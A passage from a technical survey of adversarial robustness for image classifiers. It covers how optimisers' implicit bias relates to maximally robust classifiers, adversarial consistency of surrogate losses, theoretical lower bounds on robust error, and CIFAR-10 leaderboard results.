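Each optimiser has the largest distance in one column, so a classifier that is maximally robust in one norm can be far from maximally robust in another.

Penalising the weights also lets the trainer choose the norm. Faghri and colleagues show that if training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ‖w‖∗, the solution approaches a maximally robust direction as λ shrinks to zero. An ℓ1 penalty thus protects against ℓ∞ attacks. The trainer needs a small λ but not knowledge of the maximal budget. But in adversarial training above the maximal budget, the budget fixes the equivalent λ, which may be far from zero.

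The architecture also affects which classifier training reaches, even when it doesn't change which functions the model can represent. A two-layer linear network whose first layer is a convolution can compute only linear scores, but gradient descent on its weights leads to a different classifier from gradient descent on a single layer. Faghri and colleagues prove that, for almost all linearly separable data and under conditions on the steps and on convergence, this classifier is maximally robust against perturbations whose largest frequency component is limited. With more than two layers, the theorem they rely on guarantees only a stationary point.

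These results leave out the intercept. Faghri and colleagues suggest either centring the data or adding a constant input of 1, so that the intercept becomes another weight. Adding the constant input may change the solution slightly, because the intercept then counts towards the norm, which it does not in the equivalence.

### The linear experiments

Faghri and colleagues tested the theorems on random data with 100 input dimensions, labelled by a random linear rule. They varied the number of training points from 100 down to about 3, trained for 10,000 steps, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They computed the true maximal budget by solving the minimum-norm problem with standard software.

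For each of the three attack norms, the predicted optimiser and the predicted penalty performed best, with distances close to the maximal budget. Their advantage over the other methods grew with the number of dimensions per training point. When there are few points relative to dimensions, many classifiers fit the data, so the choice among them matters more. The distances fell slightly short of the maximum because training was finite and numerical errors ruled out very small penalties. Coordinate descent converged more slowly than gradient descent.

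Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks needed the maximal budget to find the maximally robust classifier. The theorems of Li and colleagues predict a mixed solution below that budget and a finite, penalised solution above it. But the budget need not be exact in the two-point example, and even the exact value is not enough for the ten points on a line. How precisely the trainer must know the maximal budget therefore depends on the data.

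The advantage of a vanishing penalty did not carry over to deep networks. When Faghri and colleagues reduced the penalty in TRADES, which adds a robustness term to the ordinary loss, robustness on CIFAR-10 got worse. They conjecture that a larger network and longer training would reverse this.

### Why the equivalence fails for networks

The linear proof relies on the attacker being able to lower every margin by the same amount, ε‖w‖∗. Faghri and colleagues show that if a network's score is roughly linear near an input, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the score's gradient with respect to the input. Unlike a linear classifier, a network can have a different gradient at each training point, and the size of its weights does not determine these gradients. This formula also fails if the score curves within the attacker's budget.

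The best general theorem about ordinary training concerns margins relative to the size of the weights. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, state it for gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once a two-layer ReLU network's average loss is low enough for every training point to be right, its weights converge in direction to a KKT point of this problem:

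$$\min_{\theta}\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{such that } y_i\,\varphi_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\text{ for all } i$$

The KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions are the constrained version of setting the gradient to zero. For a homogeneous network, every optimum of this problem satisfies them, but the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that a KKT point need not be an optimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that for two-layer ReLU networks, a KKT point may not even be a local optimum.

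Later work extends the theorem to other optimisers. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) prove that once a network fits its training data, steepest descent with infinitely small steps starts to raise a margin specific to the optimiser. Any limit of training is again a KKT point. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) analyses these two widely used optimisers in the same terms. The norms that define these margins measure the weights, not the inputs, so the simple matching of optimisers to attacks does not carry over. Residual networks, used for most of the CIFAR-10 results above, are not homogeneous, and the 2022 survey describes their implicit bias as poorly understood.

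### When a large margin goes with a short distance

Even a true optimum of the margin problem can be fragile. In one example, 100 training points lie on 100 coordinate axes, each at a distance of 10 from the origin, and half are labelled positive. Two ReLU networks both classify every point correctly with a margin of 1.

The first network has two neurons. One sums the 50 coordinates that belong to positive points, the other sums the 50 that belong to negative points, and the score is the difference between their outputs. The second network has one neuron for each point, which activates only when that point's coordinate exceeds 5.

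| | Two neurons | One neuron per point |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at every training point | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest sum of squared weights and intercepts | 2.8 | 204 |
| ℓ2 distance to the boundary | 1 | 5 |

The attacker fools the two-neuron network by changing every coordinate by 0.1. For a positive point, the attacker lowers the 50 positive coordinates and raises the 50 negative ones. Each change is small, but the two neurons add them up. In the other network, changes below the threshold of 5 have no effect. This second network is five times as robust but needs about 72 times the squared weight norm for the same margin, so minimising the weight norm favours the two-neuron network.

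*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves a result of this kind. One step of the proof uses the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. When the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, moving a point along this sum raises the input to every neuron that adds to the score and lowers the input to every neuron that subtracts from it. Moving the opposite way therefore attacks positive points through all the neurons at once. This is the same attack that defeats the two-neuron network in the example above.

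Smorodinsky and colleagues cite other papers, by Frei et al. and Melamed et al., that describe settings where gradient flow reaches KKT points that are not maximally robust. They also cite Min and Vidal, who prove that gradient flow finds robust shallow networks on clustered data if the activation is a polynomial version of ReLU. Whether ordinary training gives robustness thus depends on the data and the activation as well as the optimiser.

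Smorodinsky and colleagues analyse a small case in which training converges to the maximally robust classifier. The data are a negative point at −1 and a positive point at 1, and the network has two ReLU neurons with fixed output weights. Once the network classifies both points correctly, gradient descent with small steps moves the threshold towards 0, where both points are at the maximal distance of 1. The threshold's position is a ratio whose numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights and whose denominator grows like ln t. For almost all starting weights, the threshold's distance from 0 therefore shrinks only as 1/ln t.

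Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, but how much that matters depends on the constant. If the constant is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.036 from its best position after a million steps, so the nearer point has 96% of the maximal distance. Halving the remaining error would take a million times as many steps.

### Adversarial training of networks

Much less is known about where adversarial training converges for nonlinear networks. Feng and Paudice list a 2022 paper by Lv and Zhu among the extensions of Li and colleagues' theorem to other linear networks and training dynamics. They add that the paper's analysis also requires exponentially small steps. If a homogeneous network can protect every training point at the chosen budget, scaling up the weights that do so still brings the objective towards zero. But the objective is no longer convex in the weights, so gradient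 descent may never bring it close to zero.

Li and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the digits 2 and 9 apart. Adversarial training with 20-step PGD lowered the loss on unaltered training images faster than ordinary training did, as in the linear case. The advantage shrank as the hidden layer grew wider. Li and colleagues suggest that wider networks have larger margins and so need a larger budget for the same effect. They measured loss and accuracy on unaltered images, so the comparison does not show how far the boundary was from the training points.

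Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, study how implicit bias affects robustness to attacks on new inputs when training minimises the worst-case loss. They show that in linear models both the optimiser and the architecture can change this robustness significantly, and they also examine the effect experimentally in deep networks. Two training runs with the same budget and worst-case loss can therefore produce classifiers with different robustness, depending on the optimiser.

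## Whether minimising the loss minimises error over a whole population

The convergence results above assume a finite training set in which some classifier can protect every point. This may be impossible over a whole population, because the same input can occur with different labels. For example, a badly written digit may be a 1 from one writer and a 7 from another. The lowest possible robust error is then above zero, and so is the lowest value of the saddle-point objective. The ln 2 bound on errors is of little use unless that value is small.

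The remaining question is whether a classifier's robust error approaches its lowest possible value whenever its loss does the same. Theorists study this assuming unlimited data and allowing every possible score function, so that only the choice of loss can cause a failure.

### Consistency without an attacker

Suppose that a share η of the population at some input has the label +1. With surrogate loss ζ, a score of s at that input costs on average

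$$\eta\,\zeta(s)+(1-\eta)\,\zeta(-s)$$

For the logistic loss, the best score at an input is ln(η/(1 − η)), where η is the fraction of its labels that are positive. This score is positive exactly when most of the labels are. For example, it is 0.85 when 70% of them are positive. Without an attacker, one can choose the score at each input separately, so minimising the average loss gives every input its more common label, and no classifier makes fewer errors.

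A loss is consistent if, for every population, any sequence of score functions whose average loss approaches its minimum also has an error that approaches its minimum. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss (one whose graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points) is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at margin zero. The logistic, exponential and hinge losses are all consistent.

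A loss is adversarially consistent if driving the saddle-point objective towards its minimum also drives robust error towards its minimum. The argument for ordinary training doesn't carry over, because the worst-case loss at one input depends on the scores at every input within the attacker's reach. Many papers therefore study calibration, which considers a population concentrated at a single input. Without an attacker, calibration and consistency are equivalent when every score function is allowed. Under attack, calibration is necessary for consistency but not sufficient.

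### Two classes on the same ball

In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022), Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues proved that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. Their counterexample has a single input with both labels equally likely. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023), Frank and Niles-Weed instead spread the two classes over a ball. Frank later described a version in which the ball's radius equals the perturbation budget ε.

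Both classes are uniform on this ball, so the two labels are equally likely at every input. A classifier that always predicts +1 has a robust error of 1/2, and no classifier does better. A classifier whose score is 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n, has a robust error of 1 because every point is misclassified under attack. The attacker can move any positive input to the centre, where its margin is −1/n. A negative input away from the centre already has a margin of −1/n, so the attacker can leave it there.

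The worst-case loss at every point is ζ(−1/n), which approaches ζ(0) as n grows. For the logistic loss, ζ(0) is ln 2, or about 0.693. No score function has an average loss below ln 2, because when both labels are equally likely, the expected logistic loss is at least ln 2 even without an attack.

| Score function | Average worst-case logistic loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10, but −1/10 at the centre | 0.744 | 1 |
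| 1/100, but −1/100 at the centre | 0.698 | 1 |
| 1/1,000, but −1/1,000 at the centre | 0.694 | 1 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.724 | 1/2 |

The second function has a lower loss than the constant score of 0.5 but twice its robust error. All these scores are close to zero, where a tiny change in the score reverses the prediction but barely changes the loss.

The failure doesn't depend on the exceptional point at the centre, because a linear score w·x fails in the same way. From almost every point of the ball, the attacker can reach both positive and negative scores, so the robust error is again 1. As the weights shrink to zero, the worst-case loss approaches ln 2.

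### The fair-coin test

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that behaviour on a fair coin decides the matter. For a continuous loss that never rises with the margin and tends to zero as the margin grows, adversarial consistency holds exactly when

$$\inf_s\;\big[\tfrac12\zeta(s)+\tfrac12\zeta(-s)\big]\;<\;\zeta(0)$$

A convex loss cannot pass this test. By convexity, the average of two values of the loss is at least its value at the midpoint:

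$$\tfrac12\zeta(s)+\tfrac12\zeta(-s)\;\ge\;\zeta\big(\tfrac12 s-\tfrac12 s\big)=\zeta(0)$$

A score of zero therefore minimises the expected loss when both labels are equally likely, and the counterexample applies. If a loss passes the test, scores near zero give an expected loss that exceeds the minimum by at least a fixed amount, whatever the share of positive labels. A sequence that minimises the objective must then avoid such scores on almost all of the attacked data. To reverse a prediction, an attack must move the score across a gap around zero. This changes the loss by a definite amount, so the loss cannot approach its minimum while the error stays above its own.

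Two losses that pass are the ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(1 − m/ρ, 0)), and the shifted sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^(m − τ)), where m is the margin and ρ and τ are positive constants. In the table, both constants are 1, and the middle columns give the loss at margins from −2 to 2.

| Loss | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Lowest average on a fair coin | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.13 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.69 | No |
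| Hinge | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.50 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 | Yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |

The ordinary sigmoid loss is not convex, but minimising it can still fail to minimise adversarial error. Its values at s and −s add up to 1, so when both labels are equally likely, the expected loss is 0.50 at every score, including zero. Shifting the curve to the right raises the expected loss at zero to 0.73, while very large scores of either sign still give about 0.50. Meunier and colleagues proved that shifted losses of this kind are calibrated and conjectured that they are consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture.

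Frank and Niles-Weed also proved that, for the ρ-margin loss, excess robust error is at most the excess worst-case loss. A classifier whose average worst-case loss is within 0.01 of the minimum therefore has a robust error within one percentage point of the lowest possible.

However, these losses are harder to minimise. The ρ-margin loss is flat at negative margins, so misclassified points give gradient descent a zero gradient, just as they do with the error count. The shifted sigmoid is nearly flat at large negative margins, with a slope of about −0.001 at a margin of −6. The theorem describes what happens if training reaches the minimum, which may be easier to approach with a convex loss.

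Some early papers count a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Meunier and colleagues object that under this convention no convex loss is consistent, even without an attacker, because a zero score minimises the loss when both labels are equally likely, yet would always count as an error. The counterexample on the ball doesn't depend on the convention, because its scores are never exactly zero.

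### Linear classifiers and other restricted classes

Real classifiers belong to a limited class, and a loss that fails over all score functions might still work within that class. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) studied this question for linear classifiers in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, which they later rewrote in full to correct it. They fixed the Euclidean length of the weights at 1 and left out the intercept, so a point's margin equals its signed distance to the boundary. A point counts as a robust error if its margin is at most ε.

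They proved that no convex loss is calibrated for this class. When an input's two labels are about equally likely, minimising a convex loss gives a score near zero, so the input lies close to the boundary and is easy to attack. Fixing the length of the weights also limits the scale of the scores, and averaging could give up a point in the ten-point example under that same limit.

Bao and colleagues compared the best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss with the best under a shifted ramp loss, using a perturbation radius of 0.1. The ramp loss falls in a straight line between two flat stretches, as the ρ-margin loss does. With the hinge loss, 10.4% of the points lay within 0.1 of the boundary, compared with 1.2% with the ramp loss. The hinge classifier was less robust in this sense but made fewer errors on unaltered points. The comparison used a single artificial dataset, so it shows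 that the difference can be large but not how often it is.

The corrected version withdraws a claim that calibration always implies consistency, after Awasthi, Frank and colleagues published a counterexample in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021). They concluded that many commonly used surrogate losses have no guarantee, and proved positive results for several families of losses under separability assumptions.

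Later work by Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong replaced these limiting statements with bounds for a given class of classifiers. These bounds compare a classifier with the best in its class, so they also cover classifiers that only approximately minimise the loss. Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), collects the results. It shows that no useful bound exists for worst-case convex losses or the worst-case sigmoid loss, under mild assumptions that most classes of classifiers satisfy. For the ρ-margin loss, it gives bounds for linear classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer. Zhong also derives smooth adversarial losses for several labels and reports that they give higher accuracy than TRADES, both with and without an attack. This suggests that the theory can guide practice, but it does not show that inconsistency was limiting the accuracy of TRADES.

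### When the best robust classifier is unique

The counterexample requires two classes that are indistinguishable even without an attack. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, calls this distribution atypical and asks which populations convex losses fail on. Her answer depends on the classifiers with the lowest possible robust error.

Several classifiers may achieve this minimum. Frank treats two of them as equivalent if relabelling any part of the region where they disagree does not raise the robust error. The best robust classifier is "unique up to degeneracy" if all the best ones are equivalent. On the ball, the classifiers that always predict +1 and always predict −1 both have a robust error of 1/2. They disagree everywhere, and predicting +1 on one half of the ball and −1 on the other raises the error to 1, so they are not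 equivalent and the best classifier is not unique up to degeneracy.

Frank proved that if the population has a density (no single point or thin surface has positive probability), a loss that fails the fair-coin test is still adversarially consistent for that population if and only if the best robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The result applies to every convex loss that is consistent in ordinary training.

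The uniqueness condition can also be stated in terms of the attack. Suppose the attacker moves the inputs of each class, within the budget, to maximise the error of the best classifier for the altered data. Uniqueness holds exactly when, under at least one such optimal attack, the two labels are equally likely only on a set of probability zero. A convex loss therefore fails when every optimal attack makes the two labels equally likely on a positive share of the data.

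Suppose two classes are equally common and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and 1. For an attack budget ε below 1, the optimal attack moves the centres to −(1 − ε) and 1 − ε. The score that minimises the worst-case logistic loss is 2(1 − ε)x, so its threshold is at 0, which also minimises the error under attack.

| Budget | Slope of the score | Robust error with the threshold at 0 | Lowest possible robust error |
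|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 1.5 | Shrinks to 0 | 69.1% | 50% |

At a budget of 1 or more, the attacker can make the two bell curves coincide, so that both labels are equally likely at every input. The minimum loss is then ln 2, and the loss of a classifier with score wx approaches it as w shrinks to zero. At a budget of 1.5, the classifier's robust error stays at 69.1% as w shrinks, whereas always predicting the same label would give 50%. Frank shows more generally that for two bell curves of equal width, convex losses are consistent exactly when the budget is less than half the distance between the means.

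If the bell curves instead have the same centre and different widths, convex losses are consistent at every attack budget. Far enough from the centre, the wider class remains more common after an attack, so predicting it there always gives a lower error than predicting the same class everywhere.

Consistency also holds when the two classes lie more than 2ε apart, even if the data distribution has no density. Meunier and colleagues had already proved that any loss that is consistent in ordinary training is also adversarially consistent if some classifier has zero robust error. This condition is the population version of robustly separable training data.

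It is uncertain how often the best robust classifier is unique. Frank cites a distribution for which the ordinary best classifier is unique but the best robust classifier is not unique at any positive budget. General conditions for uniqueness are an open problem, and her method for finding all the best robust classifiers works only in one dimension, so nobody can yet check uniqueness for a population of photographs.

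### How fast the robust error falls

Consistency gives no rate at which the robust error approaches its minimum as the loss does, so the loss could be very close to its minimum while the robust error is still far from its own. Frank's 2025 bound for separable populations gives such a rate, and she proved counterparts for three other cases.

For an adversarially consistent loss, the excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess loss for every population. The constant is 2.62 divided by the gap in the fair-coin test. For the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, the gap is 0.23, so the constant is about 11.

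For a convex loss, a bound of the same form holds if the proportion of positive labels in the optimally attacked data stays away from 50% at every input. Suppose positive labels make up 75% of the data on one interval and 25% on another, and the gap between the intervals is at least 2ε. The attacker gains nothing by moving any input, so these proportions don't change. For the logistic loss, the excess robust error is then at most 20 times the excess loss. To guarantee a robust error within one percentage point of the best, the average loss must be within 0.0005 of its minimum. With proportions of 55% and 45%, the constant rises to about 520, and it grows without limit as the proportions approach 50%.

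The two bell curves fall outside this case because inputs near the threshold have labels arbitrarily close to a fair coin. Frank's third bound covers them whenever the best robust classifier is unique. For a small excess loss u, it limits the excess robust error to

$$6\Lambda+6\sqrt{2e\,H\ln\frac{1}{2H}}$$

For the logistic loss, Λ is about √(u/3). H is roughly the share of the attacked data whose probability of a positive label is within Λ of 1/2.

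The bound is numerically very weak. For two bell curves with standard deviation 1, means 1.4 apart and an attack budget of 0.2, the average loss must be within about 7 × 10⁻¹² of its minimum to guarantee a robust error within ten percentage points of the best. Under the classical bound for training without an attack, being within 0.005 is enough. Much of this difference may come from the proof. Frank suspects that one of the constants is an artefact and leaves open how far the bounds can improve. For such populations, the result shows that robust error must eventually fall, but it doesn't give a useful stopping point for training.

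### How far the best robust boundary moves

Even when minimising the loss does minimise robust error, the resulting classifier might perform poorly on unaltered inputs. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study this for two labels and unlimited data. They compare the decision boundary of the classifier with the lowest ordinary error to that of a classifier with the lowest robust error at budget ε.

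Within any bounded region, the distance between the two classifiers' positive areas is at most a constant times √ε if the ordinary classifier's boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. This distance is the furthest that any point in either area lies from the other area. Both bounds require the ordinary best classifier to be unique, and one label to become steadily more common than the other as one moves away from its boundary.

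The bell curves centred at −1 and 1 illustrate the smooth case if the positive class is three times as common as the negative one. The best ordinary threshold is then −0.549, and the best robust threshold for a small budget ε is −0.549/(1 − ε). A budget of 0.1 moves the threshold by 0.061 and a budget of 0.2 moves it by 0.137, roughly in proportion to ε.

An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d + 2)), where d is the number of input dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and a budget ε of 0.03, this is 0.999, while √ε is 0.17. The new exponents don't depend on the dimension, and Morris and colleagues give examples suggesting that they are the best possible. However, the constants still depend on d. In the smooth case the constant contains a factor of d, and 3,072 × 0.03 is 92, so the theorem may still allow a large shift for images.

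The theorem qualifies earlier findings that robustness and accuracy conflict. Some of those findings concern linear classifiers, which may be too rigid to be both robust and accurate. When any classifier is allowed, a small budget moves the best boundary only slightly. Bungert and Stinson had shown that when several classifiers tie for the lowest ordinary error, the robust classifiers approach one with the shortest boundary among them as the budget shrinks to zero.

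Morris and colleagues study classifiers that minimise robust error itself, whereas adversarial training minimises a surrogate. Frank's uniqueness theorem only partly connects the two. Under its conditions, minimising a convex loss brings the robust error down to its minimum. However, the distance bound applies only to classifiers that minimise robust error exactly. If a classifier's robust error is only close to the minimum, its boundary may be far from the ordinary one where there is little data.

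A neural network's architecture also limits which boundaries it can produce, and gradient descent may stop well short of the lowest loss. The network also learns from a finite sample. Morris and colleagues extend their bounds to finite data, but these bounds require roughly ε^(−Cd) examples, where ε is the budget, d is the number of dimensions and C is between 1.5 and 3. In two dimensions with a budget of 0.1, that is between a thousand and a million examples. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a budget of 8 levels requires more than 10^6,900.

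## How close trained networks come to the best the data allow

One can calculate the lowest robust error any classifier could reach on a fixed set of images, although theorems about whole populations give no usable figure for photographs. On CIFAR-10, this minimum is zero when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, the usual limit. The best network on the main public leaderboard has a robust error of 26% on the test images. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap comes from the training objective.

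### The lowest possible error on a fixed set of images

Two images with different labels conflict if some altered image lies within the budget of both. A classifier gives the altered image a single label, which must be wrong for at least one of the two originals. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels, two images conflict only if no colour value differs by more than 16 levels between them.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. A distance of 0.212 is 54 levels, so no training images conflict at any budget below half that, or 27 levels. This makes 27 levels the maximal budget of the CIFAR-10 training set if we allow every possible classifier.

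| Images | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Maximal budget over all classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The last two rows leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with contradictory labels. For SVHN, this removed 3 of 73,257 images.

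A simple classifier, which returns the label of the nearest training image, reaches the maximal budget. Each training image is at least 2r from every image with a different label, where 2r is the smallest distance in the table. If an attacker moves a training image by less than r, it is still within r of its original position and more than r from every image with a different label, so the classifier still returns the right label. Yang and colleagues prove the same result for any population whose classes lie at least 2r apart.

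At larger budgets some images do conflict, and the lowest possible robust error depends on how the conflicts overlap. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate this minimum for two equally common labels. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative images, and we pair each positive image with a negative one so that as many pairs as possible conflict. If 30 pairs conflict, the best possible classifier fails on exactly 30 of the 200 images, so the lowest robust error is 15%.

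Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extend the method to more than two labels, where a classifier can sometimes do better by randomising. Suppose three images have different labels, and an attacker can turn any two of them into the same altered image, but not all three. A classifier that always gives an altered image the same label can protect only one of the three. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels for each altered image gets each original right half the time, which lowers the error from 2/3 to 1/2. If the attacker can turn all three into the same altered image, randomising doesn't help and the lowest error is 2/3. Dai and colleagues list every group of images that can be turned into the same altered image, require the probabilities of classifying the images in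 each group correctly to add up to at most 1, and use linear programming to maximise the average probability over all the images.

For attacks measured in the ℓ2 norm, the lowest possible error on the CIFAR-10 training set is still zero at a budget of 2. Shifting every colour value by 8 levels gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, which is within that budget, so this result agrees with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured.

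### Why a robust classifier may be hard to learn

A lowest error of zero means that a robust classifier exists for these particular images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that images with different labels may be closer together in the whole population, but they expect close pairs to be rare because none appear in the test sets. The distances between differently labelled images also do not measure how near a test image is to training images with the same label. A photograph of a cat could be 0.22 from the nearest dog and 0.25 from the nearest cat, and the nearest-image classifier would then mislabel it even without an attack.

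*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a robust classifier can exist for the whole population without being learnable from the training data. Its example is a family of populations in which a single input coordinate always determines the label. A learning algorithm can find a linear classifier with perfect ordinary accuracy from a sample, and every population in the family also has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.

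*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) calculates how many more training examples a linear classifier can need to be robust than to be accurate. It considers a family of populations, each of which some linear classifier classifies without error even under attack. With n training examples in d dimensions, the classifier with the largest margin has an expected ordinary error of order 1/n. But for every learning algorithm, there is a population in the family on which the expected robust error is at least of order d/n. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so for them the second rate is thousands of times the first, ignoring constants.

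The difference disappears when the classes are further apart than the attack requires. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose robust error at budget r is of order 1/(γ²n) in any dimension, provided that some linear classifier can withstand a budget of r + γ. The classes in CIFAR-10 are further apart than required, since a classifier could withstand a budget of up to 27 levels and the usual attack uses 8. However, the classifier that withstands 27 levels is far from linear, so the bound does not apply.

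### The best networks so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores released networks with AutoAttack. The paper describing it, *RobustBench*, invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks, since a defence may be tuned to AutoAttack itself. As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry at 8 levels was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table compares it with earlier entries, including two from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, a 2024 paper that revises the loss used in TRADES. WideResNet is a family of residual networks, and the numbers in each network's name give its depth and width.

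| Training method | Network | Synthetic training images | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Decoupled loss | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 85.31% | 57.09% |
| Decoupled loss | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

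Much of the progress comes from synthetic images produced by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. Combined with the decoupled loss, these images raised robust accuracy by 10.6 points, even though the network was shallower.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the training data while keeping the network and the loss fixed. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 alone had a robust accuracy of 56.9% against 40 steps of PGD. Training the same network on data that was nine-tenths synthetic raised this to 73.8%, and raised accuracy on unaltered images from 77.2% to 94.4%. Their largest network scored 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images. The AutoAttack score is higher than that of any network on the April 2026 leaderboard for which no stronger attack was known, but they measured it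 themselves and the leaderboard did not list it.

Outside attacks can reveal that a leaderboard score overstates a network's robustness. MeanSparse, a leaderboard entry that adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network after training, raised the AutoAttack score to 75.28%. A stronger attack then lowered it to 73.10%, below the original network's score.

### The predicted limit of 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much robust accuracy could improve with more computing power. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They fitted the test loss to a formula with three terms. One falls as the network grows, one falls as the dataset grows, and the third is a constant that depends on the quality of the images.

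With perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching the study's estimate of human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, more than a hundred million times as many as its best network needed. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the data and assume the same kind of network and training, so a better method could change them.

To understand the remaining errors, three members of the research team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered test images that fooled the best network. The people labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. If they also labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

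Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because an altered horse now looked like another animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%, and people's would be an estimated 96.5%. These figures come from very few participants, none of them independent. The attacks were also aimed at the network, so the results don't show how well people would withstand attacks designed to fool people.

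The 90% limit is compatible with the calculation that zero error is possible. An altered horse that looks like a bird conflicts with a bird in the dataset only if the two images are within 8 levels of each other. If the dataset has no such bird, a classifier can call the altered image a horse without a recorded error, although people would call it a bird. No classifier with human-like judgement should therefore be expected to reach zero error.

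### Robustness on training images and on new ones

A trained network may lack robustness on new images either because it is not robust on its training images or because its robustness there does not generalise. Yang and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10, using ten steps of PGD and a budget of 0.031. In the table, β is the weight TRADES gives to robustness, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting.

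| Training method | Unaltered test images | Robust accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% |
| PGD with dropout | 85.2% | 43.1% | 87.1% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 78.8% |

The attack fooled the PGD-trained network on 6.5% of the training images and 56.5% of the test images. A stronger attack would raise both figures, but most of the network's errors on test images here come from a failure to generalise. Adding dropout to TRADES lowered robust accuracy by 12 percentage points on the training images but raised it by almost 4 points on the test images. A network that is robust on more of its training images can therefore be robust on fewer new ones.

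Part of the gap comes from robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter described it in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) and tried several standard remedies. Yang and colleagues report that only early stopping helped, to a certain degree. The early-stopped network is twice as wide as the TRADES network, but its robust accuracy on the leaderboard is only slightly higher, at 53.42% compared with 53.08%.

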